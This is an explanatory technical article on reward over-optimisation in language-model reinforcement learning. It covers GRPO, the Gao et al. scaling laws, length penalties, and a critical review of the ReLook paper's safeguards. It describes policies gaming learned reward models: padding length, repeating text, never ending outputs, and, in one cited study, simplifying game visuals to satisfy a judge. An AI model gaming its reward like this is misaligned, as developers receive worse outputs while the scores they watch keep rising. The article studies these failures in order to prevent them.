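# Length penalties, advantage clipping and rejection of non-improving revisions as safeguards against reward over-optimisation

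## How training against a learned score goes wrong

Reward over-optimisation occurs when developers train a language model to raise a score that only approximates what they want. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the text stops improving or gets worse. Much of the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant has this weakness, because developers cannot write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Instead, they have a second model grade the answers and use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that get high grades.

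The language model being trained is the policy, and a text sampled from it is a rollout. A learned score is a number that another model gives to a rollout, used as the training reward. A checked reward comes from a test or a known answer, for example from running a program's tests. The gold score is the quality measure that the learned score stands in for, such as human judgement. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the learned score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

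### Where a learned score comes from

Some developers prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge and return a grade. The older and better-studied method is to fit a dedicated reward model to human preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number, r. They then fit the whole thing so that differences in r predict the human choices, using a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

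P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning if it scores one point above B, and an 88% chance if it scores two points above. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. A confident wrong prediction therefore adds a lot to the loss, and a confident right one adds almost nothing.

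The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The fitting also constrains the scores only for texts that resemble the ones in the comparisons. The reward model returns a number for any text, including kinds of text that no human ever compared, and nothing guarantees that the number is sensible for those texts.

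### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used way to train against such scores. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. One step starts with a prompt, for which the policy samples a group of rollouts. The reward model scores each of them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the rollout's advantage. Here is an invented group of four summaries of the same article:

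| Rollout | Length in tokens | Learned score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | −2 | −1.26 |
| B | 120 | 3 | −1 | −0.63 |
| C | 200 | 5 | +1 | +0.63 |
| D | 320 | 6 | +2 | +1.26 |

The standard deviation here is 1.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update then raises the probability of each token in C and D, given the text before it, and lowers the probability of each token in A and B. Two further terms restrain the update. One removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, and the other penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model. The new policy then samples new groups for the next batch of prompts.

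Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that GRPO is based on, differs mainly in its baseline. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward still to come at each token, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward.

The original GRPO experiments used groups of 64 rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens each. A learned reward model scored the rollouts, and its training labels came from checking answers. Many later users of GRPO dropped the reward model and used the results of checks directly as rewards, which matters when interpreting the evidence on safeguards.

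In the invented group, the scores happen to track length. The algorithm cannot distinguish a win for being a better summary from a win for being longer, so it reinforces everything about D, including the 319 times the policy did not stop.

The GRPO formula also averages over the tokens of each rollout, so the push on each token shrinks as the rollout grows. An advantage of −1.26 has a hundred times more weight per token in an 80-token rollout than in an 8,000-token one. Bad long rollouts therefore get a weaker correction per token than bad short ones, whatever the kind of reward.

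### The over-optimisation laws

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a synthetic set-up that most later work has copied. They treated the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then fitted much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the small models and tracked the gold score.

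They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no training; it draws n rollouts from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

To put both on one scale they measured how far the resulting distribution of outputs had moved from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over texts from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable the text has become. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone: it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, counted from zero at the starting model, follows

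- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement erodes. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The laws are empirical fits, chosen by trying several shapes of curve. The best-of-n law is better supported, since Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

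We can illustrate the shape with invented coefficients for reinforcement learning, a = 1 and b = 0.4, and a learned score that rises by one point per unit of d. Gao and colleagues saw roughly linear growth in the learned score far from the start, though they could not fit it well.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
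| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 225 | 15.0 | −1.25 |

The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), here about 4.5. From there to d = 8, the learned score nearly doubles while the gold score loses a quarter of its gain. At d = 12.2 the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. The learned score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would miss the decline.

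The peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the best stopping point from 4.5 to about 10.3 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1. A larger reward model has roughly this effect. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a stayed constant and b fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

The gold score falls more gently under best-of-n in practice, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, which are also invented values, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and is still about 1.16 with 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a given d does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

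Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two effects. First, the learned score is partly noise, so selecting for a high score selects partly for noise, and the gold score rises less than the learned one. This effect alone would never make the gold score fall, at least when the noise is well behaved. They think the fall comes mostly from the second effect, which is that optimisation moves the rollouts away from the texts used to fit the reward model, towards texts where its scores no longer track quality.

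They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and a KL penalty, in their set-up, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. These findings are limited because the gold score was itself a model's output. The experiments therefore leave out the errors that arise when human raters choose answers that merely look good.

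The gold score can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy directly on preference pairs. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. With looser limits on divergence, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the logarithm in the formula is weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall.

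### How much preference data buys

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Their model treats the possible answers as having independent gold scores drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some fraction p of those answers relevant, and the developers have M comparisons and a divergence budget K. They prove that the average gain in gold score cannot exceed

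σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

whatever procedure turns the comparisons into a policy. The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), which accounts for the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The data term rests on counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. Answers that appear in no comparison are, as far as anyone can tell, average. So the most the data can do is identify the best of about 2pM random draws, and the best of m normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

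In practice, developers should therefore let the divergence budget grow like log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the available improvement, while the extra divergence in a larger one brings no further guaranteed gain and makes over-optimisation more likely. The budget grows slowly, since doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold score, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the peak gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the data support logarithmic growth more firmly than they support the square root. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised reweighting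 of sampled answers, and left policy training and human preferences for future work. Reinforcement learning uses divergence much less efficiently than these methods, so a divergence budget calculated from this law would probably need rescaling before it could serve as a stopping rule for GRPO.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and refit the reward model on them. If they refit it k times, the law of Gao and colleagues predicts an extra b·d·log k of gold score. In the example above, four rounds at d = 4.5 would lift the gold score from 1.8 to about 4.3. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

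### What it looks like in the text

The most familiar symptom is that answers get longer. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had seen policies give very long answers where a short one was preferable. Among ordinary answers, longer ones often contain more, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality and keep giving higher scores for it at lengths no human rater ever saw.

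Repetition is a second sign that a run has gone wrong. Lambert lists repeated text among such signs, along with stock phrases, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters, and gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because the reward model accidentally learned to score them highly. Most human comparisons are between two competent answers. If no pair contained an answer that repeats its closing remark forty times, the reward model was not trained to score such an answer lower, and it may give credit each time a phrase associated with good answers appears.

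Missing end-of-text tokens are less visible to a reader and probably more dangerous. A language model stops by emitting an end-of-text token. In a longer rollout, the policy continued at more positions where it could have stopped, so rewarding length lowers the probability of that token in general. Eventually some rollouts never end, and the sampler cuts them off at the token limit. Reward models usually compute the score at the last token, which was nearly always the end-of-text token in their training data. In a cut-off rollout, the last token is an ordinary word in mid-sentence, so the score is close to arbitrary. If that score is high, the next update makes the end-of-text token even less likely.

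In maximum-length collapse, the policy fills the whole token limit on nearly every prompt, usually with repeated text. Language models tend to continue patterns already in the text, so after a phrase has recurred several times, another repetition becomes almost certain and the end marker almost impossible. Collapse can also happen without a learned score. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which search agents were judged by whether their rollouts were correct. The output first turned into a jumble of letters and symbols, and later into the same few words over and over.

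### Why a collapsed policy may not recover

Training can fail to correct such a state even when the reward model gives garbage a low score, because GRPO compares rollouts only with others in the same group. If all rollouts in a group receive the same score, each score equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, however low the score is. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage collapse and reports it in between 28% and 45% of training batches in runs on mathematics problems with checked rewards of 0 or 1. Many of those cases are harmless, since the model has little left to learn from a group in which every answer is right. The paper also finds that the early rate of collapse predicts final accuracy (R² = 0.617 across 245 configurations), but this is partly because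 a weak model on hard problems will produce many all-wrong groups and finish with low accuracy in any case.

The harmful case is a group in which all rollouts are equally bad. A training log in *CIGPO* (2026) shows this at step 200 of a question-answering run, where every rollout broke the required format and received the same rule-based penalty of −2.0, and the policy loss was exactly zero.

Reward-model scores rarely tie exactly because they are continuous, but judges that grade against a rubric often give tied scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports a run in which a single 8-billion-parameter model served as the policy and also generated the rubrics. In that run, 27% to 32% of groups had identical rewards up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. Near-ties cause a different problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences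 into full-sized advantages.

Besides ties, another problem is that an update can reinforce only what the policy sampled. If all 64 rollouts run to the token limit, the group contains no short answer to reinforce. Because the baseline is the group's own mean, the highest-scoring rollout still gets a positive advantage, and the update reinforces its tokens, including any repetition.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the GRPO objective reduces to its KL term. That term pulls the policy back towards a reference model that can still end its outputs. He and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their experiments, following what they describe as standard practice, so a group of tied rollouts contributes no gradient.

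### Where a safeguard can act

The training step offers five places to intervene, in this order:

1. Sampling. A token limit, or a sampling rule that makes recently used tokens less likely, bounds how long and how repetitive a rollout can get before any model scores it.
2. Choosing what to score. Where the policy revises its own output over several rounds, an acceptance rule keeps a revision only if its score beats the best earlier version.
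3. Scoring. A length penalty or a repetition penalty lowers the reward of a rollout directly, and can therefore change which rollout in the group comes out on top.
4. Comparing. Standardisation fixes the scale of the advantages and advantage clipping cuts off the extreme ones. Neither turns a rollout that scored above its group's mean into one that the update discourages.
5. Updating. Ratio clipping limits how far one update can move the probability of a token, and a KL penalty charges for the total distance from the reference model.

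## ReLook, a training run that uses all three safeguards

ReLook is a method for training small language models to write web pages. It combines a length penalty, advantage clipping and an acceptance rule in one training run, along with ratio clipping and a KL penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, used it to train two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their expanded version of the paper (2026) added several experiments, including a closer test of the acceptance rule.

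The training reward is a learned score from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Li and colleagues had this model grade screenshots of the pages because a test can't easily establish that a page looks right. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is an open model from Alibaba with about ten times as many parameters as the policy, and it stayed frozen throughout training.

### One rollout

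Suppose the prompt is for a classical chess board that runs in a browser. The policy writes some planning text and then a complete page in HTML, CSS and JavaScript. It can also request feedback, and the prompt includes instructions to do so unless it believes the page is flawless.

When the policy requests feedback, a sandboxed browser renders the page and takes three screenshots one second apart, starting when the page has loaded. The judge receives the screenshots, the prompt and the code. It returns a single score for this version and written comments, which become part of the rollout, and the policy then rewrites the whole page. The rollout ends when the policy stops requesting feedback or reaches the cap of three rounds.

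The policy didn't write the judge's comments, so Li and colleagues set the advantage of the tokens in them to zero. An optional loss term trains the policy to imitate the comments, so that after training it can criticise its own pages without the judge.

The screenshots cover two seconds without any clicks, so the judge can see an animation but can assess a button only by reading the code. Li and colleagues also report that the sandbox blocks inline scripts. Taken literally, this would disable the JavaScript in the single-file pages that many of the prompts request, so the description may be imprecise.

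### The reward and its length factor

The reward for a rollout is the mean of its round scores, multiplied by a length factor. It is zero if any required screenshot is invalid, for example because the page failed to render or timed out. For a rollout of n tokens, the length factor is

- 1 if n is below 12,000,
- (14,000 − n) / 2,000 if n is between 12,000 and 14,000, and
- 0 if n is above 14,000.

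For a rollout with a mean score of 80, this gives:

| Length in tokens | Length factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 1 | 80 |
| 12,500 | 0.75 | 60 |
| 13,000 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 14,000 | 0 | 0 |

The length penalty can reverse the order of rollouts in a group. A rollout that scores 80 at 13,000 tokens ends up behind one that scores 50 at 9,000. In training, ReLook rescales the judge's scores to run from 0 to 1, which does not change this order.

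The factor has no effect below 12,000 tokens, unlike penalties that apply to every token. A policy can therefore pad its pages from 3,000 tokens to 11,000 without penalty, and its reward rises if the judge scores the longer pages higher. The stated purpose is only to discourage degenerate repetition, and Li and colleagues chose the two bounds by looking at typical code lengths in their training tasks.

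However, the formula counts the tokens of the whole rollout, including every version of the page and the judge's comments. Three versions of 4,000 tokens each total 12,000, which reaches the lower bound before any comments are counted. For long pages, the length factor therefore also penalises revising.

Because the reward averages scores over rounds, a rollout that scores 60, 70 and 80 receives 70, less than a rollout that scores 75 on its first attempt and stops, even though its final page is better. A revision that beats every earlier version always raises the mean, so it increases the reward as long as the rollout stays short. In a long rollout, the length factor can reduce the reward by more than the revision adds. For example, if a first version of 6,500 tokens scores 60 and a revision of the same length scores 70, the mean rises to 65, but the rollout is now at least 13,000 tokens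 long and receives at most 32.5. The acceptance rule would still accept this revision, because the pseudocode compares the judge's scores before applying the length factor.

The zero for invalid screenshots is the only part of the reward that resembles a checked reward, and it targets a different failure, code that reads plausibly to the judge but doesn't run. About 40% of pages rendered properly at the start of training and about 80% at the end. The zeros make rewards sparse early on, but if failures were independent, all eight rollouts in a group would fail less than 2% of the time.

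Every rollout above 14,000 tokens gets zero, so if all eight rollouts in a group are that long, the policy has no differences to learn from. The factor can discourage a drift towards maximum-length collapse while some rollouts are still short, but it can't help a policy recover after it has collapsed.

### The other settings

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
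| Training tasks | 3,000 |
| Group size | 8 rollouts |
| Advantages | standardised, then clipped to between −2 and 2 |
| Ratio clipping | 0.2 |
| KL penalty weight | tried from 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Training length | at most 40 steps, batch size 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 |
| Hardware | 64 GPUs, half of them for the judge |

Li and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward, as *DeepSeekMath* does in its version of GRPO, but they standardise across the whole batch instead of within each group, so a group of near-identical rewards keeps its small advantages. The clip therefore mostly affects groups with an unusually wide spread of rewards. With standardisation inside each group of 8, only a lone outlier's advantage could exceed 2.

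ReLook also divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group instead of averaging it within each rollout, so each token of a bad long rollout gets as strong a correction as each token of an equally bad short one.

The run is short, with 40 steps of 80 minutes each taking a little over two days. If the batch size counts prompts, the policy sees each task three or four times.

### The acceptance rule

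Li and colleagues introduced the rule, which they call Forced Optimization, because they noticed that revisions often scored lower than the page they were supposed to improve, even when the judge's comments were good. The rule works as follows:

1. The policy writes a first version and the judge scores it. The best score so far starts at −1, so the rule always accepts this version.
2. If the policy requests feedback, it writes a revision with the judge's comments in view.
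3. The browser renders the revision and the judge scores it once.
4. If the new score is strictly higher than the best so far, the revision joins the rollout and its score becomes the new best. An equal score isn't enough.
5. Otherwise the revision is thrown away and the policy samples another from the same starting point, up to 10 attempts in that round.
6. If all 10 attempts fail, the policy makes no further revisions, and the best version so far is the final one.

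A revision needs no minimum margin of improvement and is scored only once, so it can pass on a lucky score. Whether that matters depends on how noisy the judge is, which Li and colleagues don't measure. Rejected attempts never enter the rollout, so the update doesn't lower their probability.

The rule replaced an earlier design in which Li and colleagues gave a negative reward to any rollout whose revised page scored below its predecessor. The policy began requesting feedback less often, since a rollout without revisions can't incur the penalty. Training became more like ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, and performance suffered, though they give no figures for this run.

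With the acceptance rule in place, the number of revision rounds rose during training and settled at about two. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that most pages have little left to gain after two revisions. The levelling off might also be due to the length factor, which heavily penalises a third version when pages are long.

### Results

Most of the evaluation uses tasks from the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *ArtifactsBench* (2025), a set of 1,825 requests for interactive pages, graphics and small games, which a vision-language model grades from 0 to 100. ReLook's two lead authors, Chenchen Zhang and Yuhang Li, also worked on this benchmark. The grader for ReLook was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that was not used for the training reward. Of the other two benchmarks, FullStack-Bench-Html runs unit tests, and Web-Bench runs end-to-end tests on 50 projects of 20 tasks each and measures the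 share of tasks passed within two attempts.

In the table, "RL only" is reinforcement learning on the judge's score with no revision. All figures are means over three random seeds.

| Benchmark | Qwen start | Qwen RL only | Qwen ReLook | Llama start | Llama RL only | Llama ReLook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample (300 tasks) | 21.59 | 24.89 | 27.88 | 21.04 | 21.67 | 23.08 |
| Easy pages (305) | 30.70 | 32.64 | 34.12 | 27.11 | 29.80 | 31.86 |
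| Games (413) | 20.62 | 22.14 | 26.72 | 19.25 | 20.61 | 22.04 |
| SVG graphics (123) | 17.70 | 18.87 | 20.92 | 20.33 | 21.64 | 22.74 |
| Web applications (447) | 25.69 | 26.73 | 28.31 | 21.91 | 23.15 | 25.42 |
| Simulations (75) | 18.61 | 18.82 | 26.36 | 19.18 | 20.44 | 24.52 |
| FullStack-Bench-Html (% passed) | 65.00 | 63.25 | 67.50 | 57.50 | 61.75 | 63.75 |
| Web-Bench (% passed) | 3.00 | 3.48 | 4.20 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.90 |

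ReLook is ahead in every row. On five of the six graded sets, the trained Qwen model also beats an untrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. On the random sample, the untrained model scores 25.73 and GPT-4o scores 33.25.

Li and colleagues argue that the gains are largest on the most visual tasks, because the judge can detect faults that text-only training misses. The table only partly supports this. The Qwen model gained 6.10 points on games, but less on web applications (2.62) than on easy pages (3.42). The Llama model gained more on easy pages (4.75) than on games (2.79).

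ReLook's scores on the six graded sets were measured with the judge available at test time. The policy could ask this 72-billion-parameter model for comments up to three times per page, while the starting models and the RL-only models had no judge. Li and colleagues also tested ReLook with the policy revising without the judge. On the random sample, the Qwen model then scored 25.44, which kept about 60% of its gain over the starting model but was only 0.55 points above the RL-only model. On games, graphics and simulations, it lost more than half of its gain. The Llama model kept more of its gain, between 60% and 86% depending on the set. Running without the judge takes 18 seconds per page instead of 123.

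The two benchmarks with tests are easier to interpret because ReLook ran without the judge on both. The improvement on them is real but small. On Web-Bench, the Qwen model's score rose from 3.00 to 4.20, or about 12 more tasks out of 1,000. With RL only, the Qwen model's unit-test result fell from 65.00 to 63.25, even as its graded scores rose.

Li and colleagues also tested the Qwen model on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems unrelated to web pages. The ReLook model scored 0.198, 7% below the starting model's 0.213. Training on page appearance may therefore have reduced its general coding ability somewhat, although Li and colleagues describe the model as remaining competitive.

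### Which safeguards the ablations tested

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much the result depends on it. Li and colleagues built ReLook up from the Qwen starting model and scored each stage on the random sample:

| Configuration | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.59 | |
| Judge's score as the reward | 24.89 | +3.30 |
| Plus zero reward for invalid screenshots | 25.84 | +0.95 |
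| Plus acceptance rule, one attempt per round | 26.98 | +1.14 |
| Plus acceptance rule, up to 10 attempts | 27.88 | +0.90 |

The single-attempt run tested whether the rule helps only because it draws more samples and keeps the best. A little under half of the rule's 2.04-point gain appears to come from the extra attempts, and the rest remains with one attempt per round.

It is less clear that the 2.04 points come from the acceptance rule alone. The 24.89 in this table is identical to the score of RL only in the main results, so the two are presumably the same run, which had no revision. Nothing in the table indicates that revision was switched on in the next row, which scored 25.84. If it wasn't, the step from 25.84 to 27.88 measures the combined effect of the judge's comments, the revising and the acceptance rule. Isolating the rule would require a run in which the policy revises with the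 judge's comments and keeps every revision, and Li and colleagues don't report one. The main results also combine the effects of several changes, and about a third of ReLook's lead over RL only on this sample (0.95 of 2.99 points) probably comes from the zero for invalid screenshots.

As further evidence for the acceptance rule, Li and colleagues plot scores over eight forced rounds of revision. The starting model gets worse after two or three rounds, while the ReLook model improves at every round. The scores come from the training judge, and if the acceptance rule was active during these revisions, the ReLook curve could not have gone down.

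Li and colleagues report no ablation of the length factor. They also do not report how long the rollouts were or how often they contained repetition, so ReLook provides no evidence about whether the factor helped. They tried limits of 1, 2 and 3 for advantage clipping and five weights for the KL penalty, but did not publish the results of either comparison. Of the three safeguards, only the acceptance rule has a measured effect.

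Changing the judge made a much bigger difference than any safeguard. Li and colleagues retrained the Qwen policy with newer judges from the same family:

| Training judge | Random sample | FullStack-Bench-Html | Web-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 27.88 | 67.50 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 28.96 | 68.75 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 32.95 | 72.50 | 8.35 |

The newer judge with 32 billion parameters added 5.07 points on the random sample, about two and a half times what the acceptance rule seems to add, and nearly doubled the Web-Bench result. Better comments at test time may explain some of the gain on the random sample, but not the gains on the two tested benchmarks, where the policy worked alone. These gains fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a better reward model slows the loss of quality, but the new judges also write better comments during training,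 and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### What the two judges rule out

Li and colleagues used Qwen as the judge in training and Gemini in evaluation, to guard against a policy that learns the quirks of its own judge. If the policy exploited a flaw in Qwen that Gemini does not share, such as a bias towards a particular colour scheme, the training reward would rise but Gemini's scores would stay flat. Gemini's scores rose, so at least some of the gains did not come from exploiting such flaws.

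The design can't catch errors that both judges make. Both are vision-language models that look at a few screenshots and read the code, and *ArtifactsBench* reports that they rank models in much the same order. That agreement gives some confidence in the rankings, but it also makes Gemini a less independent check on the Qwen judge.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, found an error that two such judges could well share. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write browser games, using a vision-language judge that watched an agent play each game. The judge tended to overlook a decline in appearance when the game worked better, and the policy learned to simplify the visuals and leave out features while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify. To correct this, they subtracted a penalty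 of up to 100 points when a page looked clearly worse than a reference page that a capable model had made in advance. The penalty still depends on a model's judgement, but that model has to compare the appearance of the two pages directly.

Li and colleagues cite the human studies behind *ArtifactsBench* as evidence that their judges are reliable, and describe all 1,825 tasks as human-validated. The Hunyuan team compared the judge with experts on 280 instances, whereas Li and colleagues describe a study of 200 tasks. The judge and the experts agreed in up to 90.95% of pairwise comparisons. The outputs came from six models, and nothing suggests that anyone had trained those models against the judges. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judges are reliable on pages from a policy trained for 40 steps to raise the judge's score.

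Plotting the training judge's score and Gemini's score at each step would show whether and when they diverge. Li and colleagues don't provide this plot or report the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The run lasted only 40 steps at a low learning rate, so it may have ended well before over-optimisation could set in. In that case the safeguards had little to prevent, and the results can't show how well they would have worked in a longer run.

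The human comparison avoids the errors that model judges share. Five annotators ran pages from the Qwen starting model and its ReLook version on 100 random tasks, without knowing which model made which page, and a majority vote settled each task. ReLook was better on 50 tasks, the same on 30 and worse on 20. It won 71% of the 70 tasks with a preference, and sampling error puts the true share between about 60% and 80%. People seem to prefer the trained model's pages, but the annotators never saw pages from the RL-only model, so we can't tell from their votes how much of the improvement came from the acceptance rule or any other safeguard, and how much from training on the judge's score.

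## Length penalties and their measured effects

ReLook gives no evidence on whether its length factor helped, but other experiments have measured how a length penalty changes a policy's output. Most of these experiments subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas ReLook multiplies the judge's score by a factor.

### Four ways to charge for length

In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in a rollout, R is its reward before the penalty, and R′ is its reward after it.

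- A fixed charge per token: R′ = R − α·n.
- A charge scaled to the spread of rewards: R′ = R + (1 − n/N)·σ, where σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch and N is a length that the developers choose.
- A free zone followed by a linear fall: R′ = R − w·c(n), where c(n) is 0 up to a lower bound, rises in a straight line to 1 at an upper bound, and stays at 1 beyond it.
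- A tolerance band around a reference length m: in its simplest version, R′ = R − α·max(0, |n − m| − b), where b is how far a rollout may stray from m without a charge.

The table applies each form to the invented group of four summaries from the explanation of GRPO.

| Penalty | A (80 tokens) | B (120) | C (200) | D (320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Fixed charge, α = 0.01 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
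| Scaled charge, N = 100, σ = 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.68 | 3.42 | 2.52 |
| Free zone up to 200, full charge of 2 from 300 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Band from 90 to 150, α = 0.02 outside it | 1.80 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.60 |

With these settings every form ranks C above D, but the outcome depends heavily on the settings. D scores one point more than C and is 120 tokens longer, a gain of 0.008 points per token. The gain from A to B, and from B to C, is 0.025 points per token. A fixed per-token penalty below 0.008 therefore leaves D on top, a penalty between 0.008 and 0.025 favours C, and anything higher favours A, the shortest and worst summary. To set a fixed penalty, developers need to know roughly how many reward points a useful token adds, and reward-model scores have no natural unit. The penalty per token is also the same at every length, so it keeps favouring shorter summaries after the padding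 has gone.

The scaled length penalty that Singhal, Xu and colleagues used in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) keeps the same relative strength whatever the scale of the reward, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies σ and the penalty by ten. The formula adds the same σ to every rollout in a batch, but this constant has no effect once the algorithm compares rollouts with a baseline. They describe N as a length the policy should not exceed, but the penalty is σ/N per token at every length, so reducing N only makes each token's penalty larger.

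Whether the scaled penalty is the right size depends on how strongly scores follow length. If scores and lengths have a correlation of ρ and standard deviations of σ and s, a penalty of ρσ/s per token removes the linear trend. The scaled penalty equals this only when s = ρN. For one of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, ρ was 0.72 and N was 100, so the penalty would have been about right if lengths had a standard deviation of 72 tokens, too weak if it was smaller and too strong if it was larger. *ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, raised this objection and pointed out that the relationship between score and length keeps shifting as the policy changes. It went back to a fixed penalty tuned by trial, although a constant cannot follow those shifts either.

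A free zone requires developers to know how long good answers normally get. Like ReLook's factor, it discourages extra length only between its two bounds. A tolerance band needs a reference length for every prompt, usually taken from a human-written answer, and is the only one of the four that also penalises answers that are too short.

### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to each of three datasets of preference comparisons, then trained Llama-7B with PPO against each reward model. After 150 to 200 training steps, the policies wrote longer answers on all three datasets.

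| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | open-ended questions | technical questions | multi-turn chat |
| Source of the preferences | human raters | upvotes | answers generated to be better or worse |
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

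For the last row, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the mean reward before and after training within each bucket. Gains within buckets would show that the policy had learned to write better answers of the same length, whereas a gain that came from answers moving into longer buckets would show only that it had learned to write more. The move to longer answers accounted for nearly the whole gain on WebGPT and almost three quarters of it on RLCD.

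The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. To get more overlap, Singhal and colleagues repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong. The share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15.1% on WebGPT, fell to 19.1% on RLCD and was 56.5% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

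On Stack, Singhal and colleagues sampled at most 256 tokens per answer at test time, and the mean after training was 257. Practically every answer must therefore have run to the limit, so the length figures mostly show where the sampler cut the answers off. They write that PPO on this dataset tended to produce answers of unbounded length. On WebGPT they limited training rollouts to 156 tokens, but the trained policy averaged 230 when the limit rose to 256, so the cap evidently did not train it to end its answers within 156 tokens.

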